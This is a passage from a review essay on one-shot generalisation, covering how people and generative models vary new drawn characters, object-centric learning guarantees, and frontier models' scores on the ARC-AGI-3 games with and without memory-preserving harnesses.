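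Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), who work in the field, make much the same criticism in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*. They review work on robot navigation, motor control and eye movements that uses models of this kind, and write that in all of it "the generative model structure was hard-coded, not learned". They regard learning structure and parameters together, at scale, as the main unsolved problem. AXIOM counts as progress in their view, but they say methods that grow a model step by step are still limited in scale, and they list transfer to new tasks as future work.

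Da Costa and colleagues also explain why removing the hand-made structure altogether would be impractical. Ten variables can be connected by cause and effect in more than a trillion patterns, even if patterns that differ only in how the variables are labelled are counted once. They propose to fix most of the structure and search over only four choices: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many independent factors it separates, and how much information it keeps about rates of change. Designers would still supply the building blocks but would no longer need to tailor them to each task. The tool agent shows how much the choice of factors can matter, since its two models differ mainly in whether they separate the two kinds of reach.

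### Attempts at harder settings

These agents also operate in very small environments. The tool agent can occupy two rooms, the maze has 105 locations, and the games use plain coloured shapes. Real environments contain far more objects, and an agent cannot always tell which of them matter.

Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, apply active inference to simulated driving. Their motivating example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic lights failed and several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions. They want an agent to follow its trained habits while its predictions are accurate, and to start planning with a world model when those predictions fail. The agent then adjusts its behaviour to reduce the expected error, and updates both its habits and its model so that similar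 situations will surprise it less.

In their simulations, this agent handled unforeseen driving situations better than Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, and better than a Bayesian method that learns a model of its environment. They also report a gain of more than 36% in inference efficiency. Driving is harder than moving between two rooms, but AXIOM was compared with stronger methods. Beating these two methods does not show how active inference would compare with the best neural driving systems.

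Neural networks can already do some of what the tool agent does, in much richer environments. Hashash and colleagues acknowledge that π0.7, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, can handle new combinations of tasks it has practised. They argue that it fails in situations outside its training and then needs people to supply the missing reasoning. An active-inference agent that revised its own model in such situations would have an advantage. AXIOM revises its model after one surprising event, but so far only in games whose basic elements its designers had anticipated.

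## Do models vary a new example as people do?

Both the program model and the neural generators can draw new versions of a character from a single example. Some researchers argue that a system that produces convincing variations has grasped the concept, because it must represent what has to stay the same and how far everything else can change. Others reply that a picture can look right even if the system doesn't represent the structure a person would see in it. For example, a network that fills in pixels might draw a good T without representing it as two strokes.

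Recognition tests provide little evidence here, because a system can recognise a new thing without modelling how it varies. As Peters and colleagues explain, people might learn a new category just by quickly adjusting the features they already use to tell objects apart. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this idea by combining image-recognition networks with simple learning rules and giving them the same unfamiliar objects as people. In the one-shot test, every model differed significantly from people, and the models generalised less well. This result is consistent with people using a generative model, but drawings are more direct evidence.

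### Neural drawings in 2019

In their three-year review of Omniglot, Lake and colleagues found real progress on classification but no new algorithm that had attempted all five tasks. A few could both recognise characters and draw them. One of these, the variational homoencoder, had an error rate of 4.8% on the easier between-alphabet test and 18.7% on the original test.

Rezende and colleagues' sequential network and the variational homoencoder produced some good new examples of a character, but others varied so much that they no longer looked like the same character. The recursive cortical network, which has more explicit parts, varied its drawings too little. The neural models also tended to produce "unarticulated strokes", ink that does not divide into clear pen movements. Lake and colleagues attributed these strokes to training on finished images, which teaches a network to make characters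 in ways unrelated to how people make them.

They doubted that these drawings would pass a visual Turing test, but nobody had run one. Their own program model did well on the test even when trained on only five alphabets, with judges right 55% of the time. Their criticism of the neural networks needed a measurement to support it, because they had designed a rival system and were judging from printed samples. Judging whether a model varies a character too much or too little also requires knowing how much people vary it.

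### How people vary a new shape

Omniglot is a poor guide to how people vary a new example, because its contributors were asked to copy each character. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight made-up shapes, one at a time, and asked them to draw 12 new members of each shape's category. They discouraged copying.

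The 1,632 drawings were real variations rather than sloppy copies. When other people saw a variation next to a deliberate copy, they picked the copy as the closer match to the original 95% of the time. Yet a further group matched 86% of a sample of the variations to the right one of the eight original shapes, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. They correctly matched 79% even among the quarter that looked least like the original.

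People appeared to agree about what to keep. Their variations kept the straight or curved edges of the original shape. On average, 71% of the original shape's area had a counterpart in its variations, compared with 18% in variations of other shapes. The parts usually stayed in the same order around the outline, although the researchers could check this in only 30% of cases because the rest had too few matching parts.

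The researchers tested which parts of a drawing mattered by replacing them with parts from another category. Correct sorting fell from 86% to 69% when they replaced the least distinctive part. It fell to 32% when they replaced the most distinctive part, such as a spike or a twirl, even though that part was often a small piece of the outline.

This is good evidence that people quickly settle on a few defining features and let the others change. The experiment may exaggerate how easily they do so, because the researchers designed the shapes by hand and gave some conspicuous features. Each participant also drew all eight shapes, so they may have noticed what set one apart from those before it.

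### Measuring recognisability and diversity

Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, scored models on the same two qualities, how easy their variations are to recognise and how much they differ from one another. A good set of variations does well on both. A model that only copies the example scores well on recognisability and badly on diversity, while a model that scribbles does the reverse.

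They argue that the usual scores for image generators do not work for this task. Likelihood, the probability a model gives to held-out images, can be higher for unfamiliar kinds of image than for familiar ones, so a high likelihood on new characters may be meaningless. The Inception score depends on how confidently a standard image classifier labels the generated images. The Fréchet Inception distance uses that classifier's features to compare the overall statistics of real and generated images. Both scores are biased even with 50,000 images, and Omniglot has only 20 per character. The classifier's features may also be meaningless for a category it has never seen.

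To measure diversity, Boutin and colleagues have a model draw $N$ variations $v_1,\dots,v_N$ of one character. A network $f$ turns each drawing into a list of features, and the diversity is the standard deviation of those features:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(v_i)-\bar f\right)^2},\qquad \bar f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(v_i)$$

If $f$ gave a single number, three drawings with values of 1, 2 and 3 would have a diversity of 1, and three identical drawings would have a diversity of 0. The researchers trained $f$ with SimCLR, a method that gives similar features to distorted versions of the same image and different features to different images. Small shifts and rotations therefore add little to the diversity.

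Recognisability is the percentage of drawings that a prototypical network assigns to the right character, given one example of each of 20 characters. The researchers checked both measures by replacing the network used to compute them. Diversity scores for individual characters hardly depended on the choice of network (a correlation of 0.86), but recognisability depended on it more (a rank correlation of 0.62 between two classifiers).

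They then compared people with two kinds of model, variational autoencoders, a family that includes Rezende and colleagues' network and the Neural Statistician, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The GANs' drawings were recognisable but too alike, while the autoencoders' were more varied but harder to recognise. People's drawings were about as recognisable as the GANs' and closer to the autoencoders' in diversity.

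The training methods probably explain the contrast. A GAN can fool its discriminator by drawing only the most common forms of a character. Training heavily penalises an autoencoder for giving a real drawing almost no probability, so the model spreads probability widely, including over some shapes that nobody would draw.

Researchers could move the Neural Statistician most of the way from the diverse extreme to the recognisable one by changing the number of drawings in each training set. Raising that number from 2 to 20 increased recognisability from 53% to 96% and halved diversity from 2.4 to 1.2, though the model still saw only one example at test. The version closest to people, which almost matched their scores, used sets of 20 and multiplied the complexity term in the free energy by 2.5.

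The match on both averages is impressive, but it came from the weak test, where no alphabet is wholly new. The averages also hid differences between characters. Rezende and colleagues' network was closer to people on simple characters, and the Neural Statistician was closer on complicated ones. More seriously, a model that changes a letter's slant and a person who changes the length of its tail could get the same diversity score. The sceptics' objection is about this kind of difference in how models and people vary a character.

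### Diffusion models and the most original drawings

Omniglot's copied characters also made it too easy for models to match people. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) therefore built a second dataset from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game in which players have under 20 seconds to draw a named object. It has 665 visual concepts with 500 drawings each, and they kept 115 of the concepts for testing. The autoencoders' recognisability fell on the new dataset, from 86% on Omniglot to 78% for the Neural Statistician and from 74% to 61% for Rezende and colleagues' network.

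Diffusion models came closest to people on both datasets. The researchers scored each drawing's originality as its distance from the example in SimCLR features, and measured how recognisability changed as originality rose. At an originality of 0.75, classifiers recognised 96% of people's drawings, about 92% of those from a guided diffusion model and 87% of those from a plain one. They therefore failed to recognise the guided model's drawings about twice as often as people's, and the plain model's about three times as often.

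Guidance exaggerates whatever is specific to the example. At each step, the model estimates how to change the noisy image $x_t$, once with the example $y$ and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

$$s_{\text{guided}}=(1+\gamma)\,s(x_t\mid y)-\gamma\,s(x_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1. If the estimate for a pixel is 3 with the example and 1 without it, the guided value is 5. If both estimates are 3, the guided value is also 3. Guidance therefore boosts only the features that distinguish this character from characters in general.

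With $\gamma$ at 2, the model followed the human curve closely up to an originality of about 0.6, but it produced hardly anything more original than 0.75. Without guidance, it reached an originality of 1.15, but recognisability fell to 70% there. No setting produced drawings that were both as original and as recognisable as people's most original ones.

One reason may be that people and the model rely on different features. The researchers asked 102 people to mark the parts of a drawing that mattered for recognising it, and compared these marks with a map of where the example most influenced the guided model. For a cat's head, people marked the ears, while the model relied on the whole outline. Someone who needs to preserve only the ears can change the rest freely, which fits what Tiedemann and colleagues found when they swapped distinctive parts.

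The human drawings in this comparison were not one-shot, because a player asked to draw a cat had already seen many cats. The model was given a single drawing of a cat, without the word "cat". The gap could therefore partly reflect what people already knew about cats, and a model that closed it would not necessarily have matched people at generalising from one example. The researchers also grouped the players' drawings by appearance and filtered them afterwards, which may have removed some that were hard to recognise.

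### Changing what the model represents

The next study found a way to bring diffusion models closer to the human scores. Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, used a model that first compresses each drawing into 128 numbers. A diffusion model then generates new sets of numbers, and a decoder turns them back into drawings. The researchers kept the diffusion stage the same and changed only how the compressor was trained, by adding a second objective to its usual one of reconstructing the drawing:

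$$L=L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta L_{\text{extra}}$$

They tried each extra objective at several strengths $\beta$ and measured how far the model's average originality and recognisability were from people's.

| Extra objective | What it encourages | Smallest distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Drawings of a concept lie close to its example | 0.04 |
| Barlow | Features survive distortion and do not duplicate one another | 0.08 |
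| SimCLR | Distorted versions of a drawing lie close together, far from other drawings | 0.12 |
| Classification | Features identify the training category | 0.15 |

The classification objective probably did worst because it keeps the features that separate the training categories, which may be useless for a new category. Two objectives that are standard in commercial image generators made the drawings barely more recognisable than using no extra objective. Combining the prototype objective with Barlow, or with one of the standard objectives, gave the most human-like results. The prototype model's map of important features also agreed best with people's maps.

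Boutin and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and machines in one-shot drawing is "almost closed". But each distance in the table is a best case, taken at whichever strength in the tested range brought the model closest to the human score. The network used to measure recognisability was also trained with a prototype objective, which may favour models trained the same way. This shared objective cannot fully explain their advantage, because SimCLR gained no similar advantage even though it supplied the features for measuring originality, and the maps of important features came from separate human data.

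A larger problem is that the main comparison reduces each model to two averages. In 2023 the gap between models and people was widest among the most original drawings, and a model's average can approach the human value even if that gap remains. The human drawings again came from *Quick, Draw!*, so they have the same weakness as before.

### Current models and new visual concepts

No published study seems to compare the variations that people and today's general-purpose image generators draw when given one unfamiliar character. Recent work comes closer to such a comparison for recognition, where the best models now perform well.

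In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026), Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima tested whether models could work out a new concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. Each example is a synthetic picture of an animal-like figure that combines a shape, a texture and a pattern. If the positive example shares its texture and pattern with the negatives, for instance, only its shape can define the concept. The model then decides whether further pictures fit the concept.

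Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, where chance is 50%. The best openly available model reached 67.1%, and simply comparing image features gave at most 61.5%. The two leading models did better on shapes (96% and 94%) than on patterns (82% and 81%). But every model's instructions included the hint that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, and even the leading models did substantially worse without it. The hint supplies much of the short list of hypotheses that a one-shot learner needs. The main results include no human scores, so they cannot show whether the models match people.

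In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They showed a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked on a seven-point scale whether the same name could apply. The alterations became larger over up to 20 steps. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings, and five models answered the same question.

People and models largely agreed that adding or removing parts mattered most, and that changes of texture or colour mattered much less. But the models applied the new name too broadly. After ten steps of deforming an object or removing its parts, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. People also became much stricter about wholly new objects than about familiar ones, whereas the models treated the two almost alike.

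Part of this may reflect a tendency to agree. Given pairs of completely different objects, one model, Qwen2-VL, still rated the shared name 6 out of 7 in 30% of cases. The five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind current models, so the result would need repeating before anyone applied it to Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

Recognising a whole object is also easier than recovering how its parts fit together. *KamonBench* (2026) uses Japanese family crests, which combine a small set of motifs and frames according to rules. After seeing a few examples, GPT-5.4 wrote one correct description of a crest's structure and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none, although both sometimes named individual parts. Two conventional image networks made at most one error on the same crests, so the pictures contained the necessary information. People learned some of the rules from a short tutorial,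 but they did a different task.

### Comparing order and parts

A better test would compare how people and models construct a drawing as well as how it looks. Judges identified Lake and colleagues' program model more easily when they could watch it draw, and newer sketching systems have more obvious problems with strokes. *SketchFlow* (2026) reports that a rival system, NeuralSVG, draws with many short, overlapping curves where a person would use fewer lines. The paper describes its own system's drawing order as similar to a plausible human one, but supports this with pictures in which the strokes are coloured by order.

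Order is harder to score than appearance. *VideoSketcher* (2026) notes that there is no established measure of whether a drawing follows a requested order, and has a language model list the parts as they appear. *Draw This First* (2026) uses Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of strokes and compares the number in the right order, $C$, with the number in the wrong order, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

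A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ordering would average 0. When the instructions specified the order of the parts, the system scored 0.78, meaning about 89% of the relevant pairs were in the right order. Within each part, the score was only 0.06. Without instructions, the system has no demonstrable preference for a human order, because its training deliberately shuffles the parts. The strokes recovered from its drawings were also fragmented into about twice as many pieces as there were real strokes.

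People seem to use knowledge of pen movement when they read as well as when they draw. In *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), people identified writing from the movement that produced it, and found this easiest when the writer went over each stroke twice. The researchers argue that the models they tested relied on simpler visual cues and lacked a sense of how movement produces writing. This is an interpretation of the models' scores, and a model that reads movement badly might still draw well.

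A more decisive experiment would give people and models the same single example and ask both to draw several variations with the same simple tools. The characters would have to be newly invented, because Omniglot has been public since 2015 and models may have trained on it. *PainterBench* (2026) already provides much of the necessary setup. Its agents draw step by step with 14 tools while looking at the current canvas, although their task is to work a given shape into the most original picture they can.

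Judges could then sort the drawings without knowing who made them, as in Tiedemann and colleagues' study, and mark which parts correspond to the example. The researchers could compare stroke order using Kendall's tau. The target should be how closely two people agree, because people do not all draw a character the same way. If a model's drawings passed for human but had different parts in a different order, sceptics would have a strong case that the model had captured only the look of the character. That case would be hard to maintain if the parts and order matched too.

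Stroke order can't be used to judge a generator that produces the whole image at once, but the researchers could still test how it treats parts. They could replace the example's spike with a twirl and ask for new variations. A model that generalises as people do should keep the twirl in nearly all of them and change the less distinctive parts more freely.

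## Must structure be built in, and must the model be updated? Evidence from unfamiliar puzzles and games

Bayesian program learning starts with built-in pen strokes, and AXIOM starts with built-in objects. Whether a machine needs such built-in structure is a separate question from whether it must update its model when it meets something new. Earlier systems cover all four combinations of answers.

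| | Model stays fixed at test | Model changes at test |
|---|---|---|
| Designers supplied much of the structure | Bayesian program learning | AXIOM |
| Training supplied most of it | Rezende and colleagues' network | MAML, DreamBooth |

We can't learn much about either question by comparing scores across this table, because the systems also had different background training and were given different tests. A mathematical proof about simple images helps answer the first question. For harder cases, much of the recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games, each designed to be unfamiliar.

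### When separate objects are enough

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that a certain kind of network will handle combinations of objects it has never seen, as long as several conditions hold. The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into an image. The numbers come in blocks called slots, one for each object in the image. (The blank slots in Smith and colleagues' agent were different, since each stood for an unknown kind of animal.)

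Suppose every image shows a triangle on the left and a circle on the right, each at one of ten heights. In the training images, the two heights never differ by more than one step, so the network is trained on 28 of the 100 possible combinations. Some training images show the triangle at height 9 and others show the circle at height 2, but none shows both.

The decoder can still draw that image if it draws each object separately and adds the results:

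$$\hat f(z_1,z_2)=\varphi_1(z_1)+\varphi_2(z_2)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the slots for the triangle and the circle, and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the parts of the decoder that draw them. The decoder learned to draw the triangle at height 9 from images where the circle was at height 8, 9 or 10. Since $\varphi_1$ receives no information about the circle, it draws the same triangle when the circle is at height 2.

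The encoder needs extra training. It has only processed images with both objects at similar heights, and nothing so far determines what it does with others. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore take the triangle's slot from one training image and the circle's slot from another, and have the decoder draw the combination $z'$. They then penalise the encoder $\hat g$ if it reads back different numbers:

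$$L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\left\|\hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\right\|^2\right]$$

The network in effect makes its own practice images of the missing combinations.

The guarantee fails if the training images leave out part of an object's range. If the circle never rises above height 5 in training, the decoder has no basis for drawing it at height 9. The guarantee also fails if one object can cover another, because a pixel then depends on both. And it fails if objects affect each other. For example, if the circle turns red whenever the triangle is four steps above it, none of the 28 training combinations shows this rule.

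Wiedemer and colleagues tested the conditions on Slot Attention, a well-known network that already has a slot for each object. Their images contained two non-overlapping shapes that varied in position, size and colour. The table gives the scores on new combinations. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 out of 1 on both measures.

| Version | Information about each object | Reconstruction of the image |
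|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With consistency training as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting values for the slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

So even for two shapes on a black background, a network with a separate place for each object still needed training to interpret new combinations.

The theorem gives conditions under which built-in structure is sufficient, but it doesn't show whether a network could do without it. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested image encoders with and without a built-in division into objects on questions about unseen combinations of object properties. The object-based encoders did better on the harder combinations and needed fewer images. Ordinary encoders matched or overtook them only when the training data were plentiful and varied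 enough, and usually needed much more computation.

This suggests that built-in structure and training data can partly substitute for each other. The one-shot drawing results fit this pattern, since the program model needed only five alphabets, while Rezende and colleagues' network struggled even with 30. But the structure has to be of the right kind. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, found that object-based models could handle new combinations of properties within a single object. They contrast these with "disentangled" models, which were designed to represent each property with a separate variable but have generalised very poorly to new combinations.

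### Games without instructions

Wiedemer and colleagues' proof excludes objects that affect one another, but in most games a player has to learn about such interactions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released a test made of such games in March 2026.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI, from 2019 and 2025, consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs with a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

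According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the test, the games rely only on basic notions that people acquire very early: objects persist, move and collide, some of them pursue goals, and shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game combines familiar notions under new rules. To keep the games distinct, the designers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions.

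Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player therefore often has to apply a rule in a harder setting after meeting it only once or twice.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical person who completes a level needs $h$ actions and the machine needs $a$, the machine's score for that level is

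$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. If people take 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves is free. The measure therefore captures how much experience of the game a machine needs, and takes no account of how much computation it spends on that experience.

The Foundation reports that people can solve all the games. It included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

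### From below 1% to fewer moves than people

In March, the best score on the games that the Foundation kept private was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores understate what the models could do, because later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, completing the first one as efficiently as a person earns less than 7% of the total. Even so, a model that did this in every game would have scored more than ten times as much as Opus 4.6.

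The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of their play to find out why. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out how it fitted into the game. In a game called cd82, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions by rotating the container before dipping it to reproduce the target pattern.

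The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as a version of Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

The third problem was that a model could beat a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions despite falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them into place. Opus kept its false theory, decided that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. Success on a level can be misleading evidence of one-shot generalisation, much like the "yes" answers that Smith and colleagues' agent gave to the parrot.

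Developers soon found they could raise scores by building more structure around a model. This software, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between moves. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model maintains a runnable program of the game's rules and predicts the result of each batch of actions before taking it. On the 25 public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with this harness and 13.3% without it, although the two runs had different budgets.

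A critic could object here, as with AXIOM, that the designers solved part of the problem. Before the test's release, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. A harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. For this reason, the Foundation excludes such harnesses and all scores on the public games from its official leaderboard.

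OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed no harness designed for the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the private games when OpenAI software preserved its reasoning between moves. In one such run at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

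The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The median covers only people who completed the level. Players also received a bonus for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to keep going but no obvious reason to save moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while the human players earned about $13 a game before bonuses. Still, Astra needed so few moves that it cannot have solved the games by trying everything. Before the launch, the Foundation had expected that machines might need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

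### Astra's symbolic notes

In the Foundation's standard setup, a model can carry written notes from one move to the next. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. In another, it planned a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the other numbers are lengths. It also listed the coordinates of the control for each operation.

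These notes separate objects from their properties, and properties from the rules for changing them, so a new situation needs only new values. The designers of the program model and the active-inference agents had to supply this kind of structure by hand.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, made of discrete elements and rules that a system can recombine. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates such models (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He described his view as very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

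Supporters of large-scale training can read the same notes as evidence for their side, because the notation came from the model. In the prompt it published in March, the Foundation tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but suggests nothing about objects, coordinates or symbols. If Astra works like earlier language models, it learned to write such notes in training, without a special component built in for it.

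The two readings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Marcus can fairly cite Astra as support for the view that symbolic models are useful for dealing with something new, but not for the further claim that designers must supply them. Astra also provides little evidence that a network could invent such structure without human help, because its training text very likely included much algebra and computer code, which people had already organised into variables and rules.

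Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and OpenAI may have given it practice on similar games. The Foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the standard ARC code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. If Astra had comparable practice with games, it would still have learned its structure, but from a wide range of closely related tasks. Its success would then be less surprising and might not extend to other kinds of problem.

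It is also unclear how much the notes contribute to Astra's play. When Astra had only its notes, its best score was 62.7%, so its preserved reasoning must have contained something useful that the notes lacked. That reasoning may be equally symbolic, but OpenAI does not reveal it. Researchers could test the notes by changing one, for example from "facing west" to "facing east", and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match. A matching change would show that Astra uses the notes to play, while no such change would suggest that they may be mostly commentary.

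Systems that rely on hand-built structure have improved too, though their scores are much lower. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a solver that tackles the still puzzles without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, guided by hand-written detectors for basic notions. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, though the two scores may come from different puzzles. This again suggests that built-in structure is most useful when data or computing power is limited.

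Researchers could test whether structure must be built in by training two networks on the same data, one with built-in objects and one without, and comparing them on hidden games as the amount of training grows. If the network without built-in objects eventually caught up, built-in structure would be a way of saving data. If it levelled off well below the other, the case for building structure in would be much stronger. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this comparison on Astra.

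### The same weights with a different memory

The Foundation's two ways of running Astra bear directly on whether the model must be updated. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both used the same weights. In the standard setup, only the notes survived from one move to the next. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories to save space (compaction). The table gives the scores on the private games at each reasoning setting.

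| Reasoning effort | Only notes kept | Reasoning also kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra could learn a new game almost perfectly without any change to its weights. It did so even with the reasoning effort set to "none", scoring 34 points more than it did at maximum effort with only its notes preserved. The amount of thinking before each move hardly mattered as long as the results of earlier thinking were available.

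In the left-hand column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard setup can carry forward. At the low setting, it would do that thinking in its hidden reasoning and lose it after every move. This is a guess, as the Foundation does not offer an explanation.

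Other models show the same gap. In the December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with notes alone and 100% with its reasoning preserved. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with notes alone, at 81.2%.

The importance of memory also casts doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played cd82, the game with the container and the paint. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning preserved and compaction switched on. So some failures that looked like an inability to understand a game may have come from forgetting. Forgetting cannot explain all of them, because OpenAI's change only tripled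 Sol's overall score, and Astra also did far better than Sol under the standard setup (62.7% compared with 7.8%).

On the active-inference view, an agent should revise its model when it meets something new. An agent like Astra constantly revises its account of the current game, while the weights of its neural network stay fixed. Either the account or the network could be called its model, so these results seem to count against the active-inference view only if "model" means the network.

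The second kind of model is easiest to see when Astra can write and run code, as it can in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the Foundation also tested it. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. When it met guards, it added a program for combat, and when it met moving patrols, it added another to predict them. A further program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. AXIOM also extends its model as it plays, but it stores its components as probability distributions and adds them by a fixed rule, whereas Astra stores them as text and code and uses a network with vast background training to decide what to add.

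So an agent has to update something to use what it has found out about a game, but Astra's results show that, for games of this length, it doesn't have to update its weights.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The ARC contests had earlier seemed to favour changing the weights. Entries must run on limited hardware without internet access, which rules out the largest models. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach remained dominant for several years.

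The breakthrough in 2024 was test-time training, in which a system updates its weights on the very puzzle it has to solve. A typical version hides one of the puzzle's example pairs and trains the network to predict it from the others, then repeats this with each pair. For pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, one step is

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\sum_i L\left(f_\theta(x_i;\text{other pairs}),\,y_i\right)$$

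where $L$ measures the error and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A puzzle with three pairs gives only three exercises, so developers usually add rotated and recoloured copies. After some steps, the network predicts the answer to the real question, and the system normally discards the new weights before the next puzzle. This is few-shot learning in the strict sense, but nothing lasts beyond the puzzle.

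In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about ten times as long to solve as ARC-AGI-1's. The winning team, NVARC, used a four-billion-parameter network, test-time training and many artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives its score as 24%, at about 20 US cents a puzzle.

*ARCANA* (2026) gives some idea of how much test-time training contributes to a small network of 48 million parameters, which solved 32.5% of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Without test-time training, accuracy fell by 7.5%, so most of the system's ability did not depend on updating weights at test time. Only one other component's removal caused a larger loss, 10.8%.

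Other researchers have tried doing without earlier training altogether. CompressARC, which ARC Prize honoured in its 2025 paper awards, starts with an untrained network and trains it on a single puzzle. It solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch during the test, using the examples from the test puzzles and a set of practice puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Like Zou and Kurtz's system for characters, these networks show that a surprising amount can be learned from the examples themselves. But their much lower scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles suggest that this can't replace background training.

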